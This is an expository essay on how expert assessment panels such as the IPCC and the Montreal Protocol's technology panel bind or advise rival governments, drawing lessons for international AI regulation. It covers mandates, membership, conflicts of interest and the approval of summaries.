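# Binding scientific assessment bodies for AI regulation across competing states

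## What it means for an expert finding to bind rival states

Governments that share a danger often ask a panel of experts to report on it, as they have for the ozone layer, the climate, fish stocks, toxic chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The experts report what the evidence shows, and the governments decide what to do about it. But governments gain and lose different amounts from acting. Restricting a chemical may spare every country the same harm while closing factories in only three of them, which gives those three an economic reason to reject the report even if its science is sound.

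Such arrangements usually involve an assessment body and a decision body. The assessment body is a panel of experts that reports what researchers know about a question but does not make rules. The decision body is the meeting of governments, or the regulator, that makes the rules. The assessment body gives the decision body findings, which are statements of fact, probability or technical feasibility. Both sides tend to want a clear separation between the two bodies. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) points out that scientists guard this separation to protect the credibility of their work, and politicians guard it to protect their claim to represent people. But the separation also means that a finding has no legal effect on the decision body unless a rule gives it one.

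### The ozone panels and the climate panel

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty took effect in 1989, and every UN member state has since joined. It has three assessment panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel reports on how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on what could replace restricted chemicals and at what cost. Article 6 of the treaty, which UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* reproduces, requires the parties (the states that have joined) to reassess their controls at least every four years on the basis of the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels at least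 a year before each review. TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy"; the Meeting of the Parties makes the decisions. In July 2026, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), TEAP gave delegates a first estimate of the money that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029, and left the parties to negotiate the sum at their November meeting. The parties have amended the treaty five times, according to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, most recently at Kigali in 2016.

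The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its 195 member governments decide which reports to commission, volunteer scientists write them, and the governments then approve each summary line by line. The IPCC's mandate was originally broader. Hughes recounts in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that it included response strategies and even possible elements of a climate convention. In 1990 the UN General Assembly gave the negotiations to a separate committee, whose work led to the UN climate convention of 1992, while the IPCC continued to produce assessments. Its reports underlie the climate negotiations, and the IPCC (2024) describes them as relevant to policy without prescribing it. A new report does not change any country's legal obligations.

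Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN has also had an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI since February 2026, and that its forty experts are to synthesise existing research in annual reports. The reports are not binding.

### Five degrees of force

"Binding" can mean several things. A finding may carry any of five degrees of legal force:

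1. Publication. The assessment body releases the finding, and governments may do what they like with it. IPCC reports work this way: they "do not tell policymakers what actions to take", in the words of the IPCC (2021).
2. A duty to consider. The decision body has to take up the finding before it decides, and can then decide against it. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol creates a duty of this sort.
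3. A presumption. The law treats the finding as correct until someone proves it wrong. Imagine a trade treaty under which a country may ban any product that the panel has found dangerous, and an exporter who objects has to carry the burden of proof.
4. A trigger. A stated finding starts a stated consequence with no new negotiation. A loose relative is the famine-monitoring scale in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, where a country's passing level 2 of 5 can set off intervention.
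5. Conclusiveness on the facts. Nobody may reopen the finding, whether in the decision body or in court. Imagine two states on a river that let a named laboratory measure the mercury in it and agree in advance to accept the number.

A finding is binding if it changes what a state or company must legally do, or if a decision body cannot lawfully disregard it. Publication alone does not make a finding binding. A duty to consider a finding barely meets the definition, because parties can fulfill it by reading a panel's report carefully and then leaving every limit unchanged. The famine scale is also a weak case, because crossing its threshold allows a response but does not require one.

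A treaty can specify what follows from a fact (a trigger) without settling what the fact is (conclusiveness), or the reverse, so the list is not a simple ranking. The two river states could treat the mercury figure as beyond dispute and attach no consequence to it. Or they could agree to shut a smelter above a certain mercury level and then spend years arguing about whether the river had reached it. An arrangement meant to hold against a reluctant government probably needs some of both.

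Making a finding more binding is not always better, because it gives governments more reason to try to influence the finding. Hughes reports something similar even for the IPCC, whose reports are not binding: as governments have taken more interest in its work, the politics around every part of that work has grown.

### Conflicts over facts, costs and power

A government might resist a finding because it doubts the finding. It might also accept the finding but object to bearing the cost, or be able to afford the cost but still refuse because a rival would come out ahead. An assessment body has the means to settle only the first of these conflicts, which is over facts. The second is over who pays, and the third is over relative power.

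Suppose two states, A and B, would each avoid damage worth 10 if both restricted a product. The restriction would cost A 4 and B 12, so A would gain 6 and B would lose 2. If B refuses because it doubts the damage, a good assessment can show that the damage is real. But B may accept the science and still refuse, and by its own accounting it would be right to. A payment from A would persuade B, and any amount between 2 and 6 would leave both states better off. They would have to choose the amount by bargaining or by a principle of fairness, because measuring the damage can't determine it.

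Now suppose that each state also minds its rival's gain, and subtracts a fraction *k* of it from its own. When *k* is one half, the range of payments that both would accept shrinks to between about 3.3 and 4.7. When *k* is 1, the range disappears, because the two states' scores then add up to zero and any improvement in one lowers the other by the same amount.

Evidence can still help by changing the stakes. If the assessment shows that the avoided damage is 20 and not 10, B gains 8 with no payment, so the dispute over cost no longer blocks a deal, even though it remains unresolved. The dispute over power remains because A gains 16, which puts B further behind, and if B cares only about the gap, it will still refuse. That reasoning fails only if the damage would be so great that neither state would have a lead worth having. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe they are in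 that situation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that many signatories of nuclear treaties presumably considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk, whereas states may hold stronger or weaker beliefs about the risks of AI.

The same paper suggests that what states want from an AI agreement may depend sensitively on how far the leading country is ahead of the next, and it works from an American lead over China of about seven months. The leader would lose its advantage under a limit that stopped it and let the follower catch up, and the follower would stay permanently behind under a limit that froze both where they stand. Even if a panel established beyond doubt that models above a certain level are dangerous, the two governments would still have reason to fight over how a limit would affect the gap between them.

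In practice the three conflicts are hard to tell apart, because a government with a stake in costs or power has good reason to argue about facts. Cash and colleagues cite earlier work on how actors who dislike an assessment's implications play up its uncertainties to damage its credibility. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered the IPCC's consensus procedure vulnerable to governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. They also thought the IPCC's reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. Political pressure could explain that, but so could ordinary scientific caution. The participants expected an AI body to come under similar pressure, because the companies building the most advanced systems have commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of those systems conservatively.

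The assessment is still necessary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate and biodiversity. That seems right, because states that disagree about whether a harm exists can hardly bargain over who should pay to prevent it.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

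Some assessments change what governments do without having legal force, while others have no effect. The best-known explanation comes from Cash and colleagues, in a 2002 working paper and then a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that information influences decisions when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information is relevant to a choice the users actually face, credible information meets scientific standards, and legitimate information comes from a process that users regard as fair and attentive to their concerns.

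Strength in two of these does not make up for failure in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was respectable science, but it addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. Timing matters as much as content. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark 2001) contrasts that failure with the ozone assessment of 1985, which appeared just when the future negotiators of an ozone treaty were looking for an authoritative account. The early IPCC ran into trouble over legitimacy because participants from developing countries asked why so few of its scientists came from countries like theirs.

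Each audience judges all three qualities for itself, so a single report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with a state geological survey's study of an aquifer. State officials trust the study because the survey employs the best geologists in the state, but local landowners don't because they think those geologists do not understand conditions on their land. An international panel faces the same problem with rival powers, since a report written by one side's best laboratories may be excellent and still carry no weight with the other side's government.

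Efforts to raise one quality often lower another. Involving officials in choosing the questions makes a report more relevant, but it can also make the science look political. Excluding them protects credibility, but the experts may then answer questions that nobody in government is asking, and those excluded may call the process unfair. Widening the membership helps legitimacy but can blur the focus. The chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* argues that if the IPCC's members want it to be still more relevant to policy, they may have to modify or give up its aim of policy neutrality. Sometimes a single change improves more than one quality. Adding scientists from developing countries, for example, can bring in missing knowledge and make the process fairer. Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for the balance.

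Their evidence has limits here. It comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and comparative case studies of groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In several of those cases, the users badly wanted the information. Groundwater managers in Texas were ready to restrict pumping in the late 1990s and lacked only credible models to persuade local people. But if a government expects to lose money or standing from a finding, the three qualities may win its attention without winning its compliance.

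The IPCC now faces one of these trade-offs. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, Third World Network, 2026) describes a dispute over when the three main reports of its current cycle should appear. Some governments want all three in 2028, in time for the next global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of collective progress. Others want the work spread over 2028 and 2029, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The earlier date would make the reports more relevant, but the later one would give authors and reviewers more time, and its supporters say it would keep the science from being bent to a political calendar. By October 2026 governments had four schedules to choose from, all of which would deliver only the first report before the technical phase ends,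 and they had chosen none. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that at the resumed session in early December they agreed to fund another year of work and again put off the decision on dates.

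## Setting the panel's mandate and choosing its members

A government that dislikes a finding can object to the question the experts answered or to the people who answered it, so whoever designs an assessment body has to settle both before the work begins. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel, TEAP, is a useful model because the parties have put nearly every such choice in writing. They adopted the current rules in 2012, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, and the full text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. (The secretariat is the treaty's administrative office.)

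### Which questions the experts answer

TEAP contributes to the periodic reviews under Article 6 and answers any other questions the parties raise at their annual meetings. It makes recommendations only on request. It must stay out of policy and may not judge the merit or success of any country's plans, strategies or regulations. If a panel graded national regulations, every government with a poor grade would have a reason to attack its findings on chemistry as well.

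Technical assessment is hard to keep separate from policy advice. In July 2026 TEAP warned delegates that broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, could remove some alternatives to the substances the treaty controls. By IISD's account, it also advocated closer alignment between the rules of different jurisdictions. When the EU, which was considering such restrictions, raised questions, TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral" and was not targeting any single country. Identifying which products a ban would remove is a technical matter, but urging governments to align their rules comes much closer to policy advice.

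A good question for the panel is one whose answer the decision body can use directly. In 1990 the parties asked TEAP for the "earliest technically feasible dates and the costs" of reducing and then ending the use of methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent. They did not ask whether to ban it. The parties can put a date and a cost almost straight into a schedule of limits, and they remain free to choose a later date if they think the earliest one is too expensive.

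Edward Parson described the opposite case in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). The IPCC asked its authors to assess ways of reducing emissions in general and organised their chapters around broad issues. Few of the authors came from industry. Parson thought the IPCC's work on atmospheric science was excellent, but found its work on reducing emissions too diffuse to be much use to policymakers. He proposed narrower questions, such as how far steelmakers could improve their processes or how to make household appliances more efficient.

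The parties can also give a panel a precise question that is the wrong one. TEAP's July 2026 estimate of the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 followed terms of reference that the parties had agreed the previous November. Under those terms, TEAP measured each country's required cuts from its baseline (the past level of consumption from which the treaty counts reductions) rather than its current consumption. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes and a target of 90, but now uses only 70. It has already met the target, yet a calculation from the baseline still budgets for ten tonnes of cuts.

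TEAP's total was between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. TEAP may have answered its assigned question well, but Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted a figure that started from actual consumption, and the American delegation complained that TEAP was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia and other developing countries wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified. A working group met every day that week to draft instructions for a supplementary report, and several parties opposed any estimate that started from the latest consumption. The study's instructions reflected the dispute over who pays, so TEAP could not settle it by calculating more carefully. If the parties had asked for both calculations at the outset, they would at least have known how much of the total depended on the starting point.

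### Who nominates and who appoints

A government must nominate each member of TEAP, and the Meeting of the Parties then appoints members for terms of up to four years. Nominating members gives governments less reason to call the panel an outside body, and appointing them jointly prevents any one government from filling a seat on its own. Five technical options committees work under the panel, covering foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. The committees' co-chairs choose the other members after consulting the governments concerned. Under the rules, each committee is expected to have about 20 members, but the medical and chemicals committee and the refrigeration committee each have about 40. TEAP also publishes a yearly list of the expertise it has and lacks, which makes it harder for a government to nominate someone merely because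 they are convenient.

Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Current representatives of a party may not serve, but other government employees may. TEAP (2026) lists an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency among its three co-chairs. The ban on instructions is weakened by the reappointment process, because a member who wants another term needs a new nomination from a government. Members are safer during a term, because dismissal requires a two-thirds vote of TEAP itself and a dismissed member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties.

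The panel should have about 18 to 22 members, few enough for everyone to argue over a draft, while the committees supply the detailed knowledge. The UN's AI panel, which released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, has forty (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). About half the members should come from developing countries, both to avoid the complaint about representation that the early IPCC faced and to help the panel judge what is technically feasible in different regions. For example, a refrigerant that works in one region may be unavailable, illegal or useless in another, and a panel without members from hot or poor countries could easily call a substitute feasible when it is feasible only in Europe.

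In May 2026 TEAP had 21 members, of whom 48 per cent were from developing countries and six were women. Six members were senior experts, whom the panel adds to fill gaps in its knowledge, although its rules provide for no more than four. The rules also make English the only language for meetings and reports, which must narrow the field of candidates more in some countries than in others.

The parties had much less control at the start. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, set up the first panels without the parties' permission and asked for their endorsement eight months later, according to his account quoted in TEAP's history of its own work (TEAP, 2007). Stephen Andersen, an American official who became a TEAP co-chair, then joined others in a worldwide search for engineers and scientists (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015, *Introduction to the special issue on ozone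 layer protection and climate change*). Parson credits this early freedom with much of the panel's effectiveness. The later rules reduce that freedom but give the panel a stronger claim to speak for all the parties.

### What industry engineers add and endanger

Between 1989 and early 2007, 47 per cent of the people who contributed to TEAP and its committees came from industry, far more than from government or universities. The parties had reasons to accept the apparent risk of industry capture.

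Earlier studies of how far CFC use could be cut had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, at any price. Rand estimated 25 per cent and the committee 50. Both had surveyed the industry, and a few industry experts sat on the committee, but supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to challenge what the companies told them. Ten years later a panel made up largely of people from companies that used CFCs concluded that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. Technology had improved in the meantime, so the change of membership can't explain the whole gap. Still, Parson reports that the feasibility estimates of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) usually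 turned out to be accurate or slightly cautious.

Working engineers also knew about products that no journal had yet described. The organisers let the technology panel consider this evidence, which kept its reports up to date but meant giving up the usual protection of peer review.

According to Parson, timing mostly explains why a company would lend its best engineers to a body that might recommend restricting its products. The panel started work shortly after the 1987 treaty had required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Companies that used the chemicals had to replace them anyway, and the working groups let them solve the problem together, with protection from antitrust law. Their engineers also gained valuable information about where the market was heading. When participants thought they could still block further controls, few took the work seriously and the reports were technically weak. A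 designer who wants to recruit industry experts should therefore probably get some restriction into law first, even a modest one.

An engineer from industry may also defend the existing product, or steer the panel towards the substitute that his employer sells. To guard against the first risk, the parties kept employees of CFC producers off the panel in 1989 and 1990, because those firms had a long history of obstruction. The parties admitted these employees once the companies supported further cuts and had turned to developing alternatives. They never again barred a producer's employees, even when the company opposed the treaty.

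Methyl bromide, which many farmers used to fumigate soil and wanted to keep, tested that policy. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the methyl bromide committee, recalled it as a "target of aggressive business interests intent on dominating the debate", and the parties eventually supported restructuring it. Canan and colleagues write that the episode threatened the scientific basis of the whole treaty, and name Australia, Canada and the United States as the governments behind the agricultural lobby. These accounts come from insiders (Andersen co-wrote one and co-chaired the task force behind the other), who had little reason to exaggerate the damage to their own institution. A company is much harder to deal with when its government supports it, because the government also nominates experts and votes on what to do with their findings.

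### Why a rival discounts an interested expert

An expert loses influence if listeners know that he wants something from them, even if he never lies outright. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel used a mathematical model of advice to work out how much influence he loses.

Suppose a government must choose how deeply to cut the use of a chemical, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ideal cut, *s*, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only an expert knows where. The government's loss is the square of the distance between the cut it chooses and *s*. The expert's loss is the square of the distance between that cut and *s* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. He may be biased because he works for a company that sells a substitute, for example. He can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

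The expert won't stay honest if he reports exact numbers. If the government believed every number, he would add *b* to the truth. The government would learn to subtract *b*, and he would add more. But he can still be believable if he reports broad categories, such as "low" and "high", because reporting a category too high would push the government further than even he wants.

For the categories to hold, an expert whose *s* falls exactly on the border between two of them must be indifferent between the two messages. The government answers each message with the midpoint of its category, so the expert's ideal, *s* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has width *w*, the widths of *N* categories add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must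 be below 1, which limits how large *N* can be.

When *b* = 0.05, three categories give 0.6, which is allowed, but four give 1.2, which is not. The lowest category has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each of the others is 0.2 wider than the one before.

| Message | Values of *s* it covers | Cut the government chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
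| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The government's average loss falls from 0.083 with no advice to 0.016, so a slightly biased expert is still well worth hearing. With *b* = 0.25, two categories give exactly 1, but the value must be below 1, so only one category remains. The expert's words then carry no information, and the government picks 0.5 whatever he says, even if he knows the answer perfectly.

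The categories are narrow at the low end because an expert who reports "low" is speaking against his own interest. The reverse is true for an engineer whose employer uses the chemical and wants a small cut. He is most informative when he reports that a deep cut is feasible. This may be part of why governments listened when engineers from firms that used CFCs told them the phase-out could go faster.

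An expert's bias also depends on who is listening, which matters a good deal between rival states. An engineer's preferred cut might be 0.05 above what her own government would want and 0.25 above what a rival would want. If each government consulted her separately, she could send three usable messages to her own government and none to the rival.

The model is too pessimistic in some ways, because its expert speaks only once, has no reputation to lose, and makes claims that nobody can test. But it is optimistic in another way, because it gives the largest number of messages that could be credible, and a government that has decided to ignore the expert can always learn less.

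### What opposed interests can repair

TEAP guards against bias mainly by appointing people whose employers have competing interests. Parson, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes working groups that brought together advocates of rival substitutes and engineers from user firms that would bear the cost of moving too fast. The members knew enough about one another's technology to catch weak claims.

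The model helps show why this can work. Suppose one engineer wants the cut 0.05 too high, another wants it 0.05 too low, and both know that the right cut is 0.40. The second engineer would prefer the truth to any figure above 0.40, and the first would prefer it to any figure below. If each of them can prove the truth, for example with test results, there is no false figure that both would accept.

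If neither engineer can prove the right figure, the government has only two conflicting claims. Averaging them gives the right figure only when the engineers exaggerate equally in opposite directions. If one overstates the figure by 0.15 and the other understates it by 0.05, the average is 0.05 too high.

Balancing a panel's membership does not correct a bias that all the members share. TEAP's recruiters wanted people with a "can-do" attitude to replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and TEAP's history describes the members' common interest as phasing out those chemicals and a conflict of interest as working against the phase-out. A government that doubted the phase-out could fairly have called the whole panel biased. The best reply is that the panel's estimates held up, but nobody could have known that in 1989. Balancing nationalities does not prevent a shared bias either, since members from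 ten countries may all work for companies that sell the same kind of product.

Very high stakes cause a different problem. Parson found that when participants expected a panel's judgment to bring large gains or losses to particular firms, they stopped sharing what they knew.

### Disclosure, strong opinions and recusal

TEAP's members must disclose possible conflicts of interest and who pays for their participation every year, and must report any material change within 30 days. A conflict is a current interest of the member, or of a partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would see as seriously impairing the member's objectivity or giving someone an unfair advantage. Members must declare patents, shares, jobs, paid research and any significant advice to a government on carrying out the treaty. The last item is well chosen, because by 2007 TEAP had had more trouble enforcing its code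 of conduct with government employees and their paid consultants than with people from industry.

In the terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, disclosure reveals the size of an expert's bias, *b*, to the listener but does not reduce it. In 2007 Nick Campbell, who sat on TEAP's medical and chemicals committees, disclosed that he worked for Arkema, a French producer of CFCs and their replacements, held stock options in the company, and chaired a European committee of fluorocarbon producers. Readers of his contributions knew how far to discount them, and the committees could still use his expertise.

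Members may withhold information for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all discussion of related topics. Without this requirement, members could easily use secrecy to avoid disclosure. But in a field where most experts work under confidentiality agreements, the rule could leave very few panel members able to take part. The rules also cover only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the hope of being hired one day.

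These rules do not treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest. If they did, opponents could disqualify almost anyone who had studied a subject long enough to reach a conclusion, and the panel would lose the disagreements it needs. The terms of reference instead call for members with different perspectives, balanced as far as possible.

When a dispute over a conflict of interest arises, the member and the co-chairs first try to resolve it by talking, with an outside mediator if necessary. If that fails, TEAP can recuse the member from a defined area of work by a three-fourths vote in which that member takes no part. In a panel of 21, this means 15 of the other 20, so a bare majority cannot exclude a colleague it finds inconvenient, but any six members can block the recusal of someone who ought to step aside. The Ozone Secretariat's text requires only a two-thirds vote to dismiss a member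 altogether. TEAP can also let a recused member join the discussion but not the decision, and even a fully recused member may answer questions if the others ask.

None of these rules provides pay for the members, who are volunteers and may spend up to half their working time on the role. In 2026 TEAP reported that some companies had become unwilling to cover travel costs or give their employees time off for meetings. If the companies with the least at stake withdraw first, a growing share of the remaining engineers will work for the companies that care most about the panel's findings.

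## Deciding who approves the report

After the experts draft their findings, someone has to approve the final text, and whoever does so can also delete sentences from it. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary, which is the part officials are most likely to read. In the ozone regime, the experts approve the text themselves.

### How a draft becomes final

Governments begin an IPCC assessment by agreeing an outline for each of its three main reports, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. Agreement can be hard to reach, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes a session in Hangzhou on the current outlines and timetable that ended more than 30 hours late. Scientists then write the chapters. Experts review them first, then experts and governments together, and finally governments alone,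 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

In the last round, governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers. The scientists who wrote it revise it and then meet government delegates in a plenary session to go through it sentence by sentence. When a delegate objects to a sentence, the scientists explain it or offer new wording, and the discussion continues until there is consensus. Any new wording must still agree with the chapters being summarized.

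Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole, without discussing each line. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2018), authors can afterwards change a chapter only to fix minor editorial points or to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must identify the changes in writing. The summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters, even though the chapters limit what delegates can put in it.

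TEAP's committees also work by consensus, but only among their own members. If some members disagree, the report must reflect the dissenting views. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts, although anyone may submit information. TEAP reviews a committee's final report and may attach comments, but must pass it to the Meeting of the Parties "without modification", apart from editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have agreed. In the Ozone Secretariat's text, "without modification" applies only to TEAP, but the rules include no stage at which governments edit the report.

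Governments still influence TEAP through the questions they ask and the members they nominate. But a government that dislikes one of TEAP's numbers has to argue against it after everyone has seen it.

### What line-by-line approval does to a text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the draft that governments received for review with the final version for all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The average fifth-assessment summary went from 8,309 words to 10,518.

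For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also logged every change and coded its purpose. They counted 886 changes, of which the authors made 598 before the plenary session and 288 during it. The earlier changes were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance rose from 6 per cent of the purposes before the plenary to 15 per cent during it, while scientific rigour fell from 18 per cent to 10.

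Much of this was probably benign, but three of the study's four authors had helped edit the report whose summary they coded. Mach did the coding herself, and one co-author checked it. Their eleven categories included changes in how heavily a claim was qualified, but none for making a claim weaker. Separating the two stages also understates governments' influence, because the report's authors made the earlier changes after reading governments' written comments.

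The study is more informative about particular passages. Mach and colleagues selected politically sensitive material from the fifth assessment and counted its words before and after approval.

| Subject of the passage | Words in draft | Words in final |
|---|---|---|
| Decadal variability and the "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
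| The climate convention's objective (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 |
| The climate convention's objective (synthesis summary) | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |

Sensitive passages usually grew because delegates wanted more explanation or context. When delegates could not agree at all, the passage was shortened or removed. Two boxes on the same objective had opposite outcomes in two sessions, so the subject alone did not determine what happened. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the difference to how the scientists chairing a session managed it.

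The best-known deletions came in 2014, when three figures and ten figure panels were removed from the summary on cutting emissions. They showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a chart showing emissions rising fastest in countries that had recently become richer would raise the question of whether those countries should still have the lighter duties of poor ones. The choice of groups could favour one side in the talks even if nobody disputed the facts about emissions.

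The dispute reached *Science* that year, where David Victor and two co-authors wrote about how to categorise countries. Mach and colleagues report that Navroz Dubash and colleagues, also writing in *Science*, wanted scientists and governments to keep producing the summaries together rather than insulate the science from politics. Both positions have some merit. Authors who had talked to delegates earlier might have found a grouping that everyone could accept, but they might also have learned to leave the subject out.

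The text of that summary grew by 27 per cent, so a word count would have missed the loss. Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. Six of the eight had ratios below 0.2. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions scored 0.33 and the 2007 summary on impacts scored 0.47, and both came out of unusually tense sessions. The tension may have caused the deletions, or heavy rewriting beforehand may have irritated the delegates. The study can't show which explanation is right.

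A finding can survive strong opposition if its authors prepare for it. In 2013 the summary on physical science included the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time. *Changing climate change* lists China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and delegates reportedly approved it last. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of the opposition and checked their text sentence by sentence in advance. The approved passage on cumulative emissions was nearly twice as long as the draft.

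### Whether the summaries understate risk

When a summary needs consensus, governments that want stronger language have a veto, just as reluctant ones do. The rule alone therefore doesn't support the common suspicion that consensus weakens a summary to whatever the most reluctant government will accept.

Consensus weakens a text when the governments that want weaker wording are also content to have no wording, which is probably common when the subject is the danger of a product they sell. Suppose the chapters support any wording between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale of alarm. Government A would rather have no sentence than one above 6. Government B wants 8 but would take 6 over nothing, so the sentence comes out at 6. If B refuses to go below 7, the sentence is dropped, which A prefers to a 7.

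EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* drew on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report and concluded that countries including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the report's message. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which a former IPCC lead author co-wrote, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements because of critical comments during review. That would weaken the text before delegates edited it, so comparing drafts would not reveal the effect.

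There are also cases on the other side. The carbon budget survived, and the IPCC's most embarrassing error was an overstatement. Its 2007 report predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years, and *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* counts that prediction among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures. One bad prediction is weak evidence about the general direction of error, but it shows that several rounds of review can miss an overstatement.

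Mach and colleagues measured length, purpose and readability, so their results cannot show whether the summaries understate risk. A direct test would give outside readers the draft and final versions of each sentence, without telling them which was which, and ask them to rate the strength of the claim. Comparing old projections with later measurements would not isolate the effect of government approval, because scientists can be too cautious on their own. There is good evidence that approval has removed politically awkward material, particularly groupings of countries. It is plausible that approval also makes the summaries systematically understate the physical danger, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

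### What governments' signatures are worth

The case for approval is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed sentence by sentence. A delegate who calls a finding exaggerated has to explain why his own government approved it. This matters because the summary is the part people use. *The Politics of Approval* describes the summary's sentences and figures turning up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations.

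Mach and colleagues credit the process with building joint ownership, but they did not measure that ownership. It may be felt only by the officials who took part. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that members of the British parliament underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak, although their government takes part in approving the IPCC's summaries. Approval also doesn't prevent a government from later refusing to welcome a report or leaving the IPCC.

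Approval causes only part of the delay that people often attribute to it. An IPCC cycle lasts around six and a half years, but the approval session for a summary takes several days, and most of the rest goes on choosing authors, drafting and review. TEAP answered the question about the Multilateral Fund in about eight months, but that question was much narrower. Approval adds much more delay when governments also control the calendar.

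### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments do not usually negotiate an IPCC timetable, according to Climate Analytics (2025). For the current cycle, the scientists who lead the three working groups proposed approving their reports in May, June and August 2028, before the Paris Agreement's global stocktake concludes at the end of that year. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, Kenya and South Africa were the main opponents. By October 2026, when a meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a decision, governments had failed to agree six times in a row.

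Bomzan lists the four schedules left after Addis Ababa. The earliest would finish in September 2028 and the latest in July 2029, only ten months later. Governments have argued over the schedule for nearly three years, according to *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026). The choice of schedule determines whether the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions arrive before or after the stocktake ends.

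The small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). India, Saudi Arabia and their allies object that a compressed schedule makes reviews overlap, which is hardest on ministries and scientists in developing countries. That is a real problem, though the poorest countries, which presumably have the smallest ministries, mostly want the earlier date.

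At a session in Bangkok in March 2026, India also pointed out that finishing in time for this stocktake would not solve the timing problem for the next one, because stocktakes come every five years and IPCC cycles last longer. The IPCC had noticed the mismatch by 2017 and considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with interim updates, and the existing cycle with special reports added. The group it set up to choose between them deadlocked.

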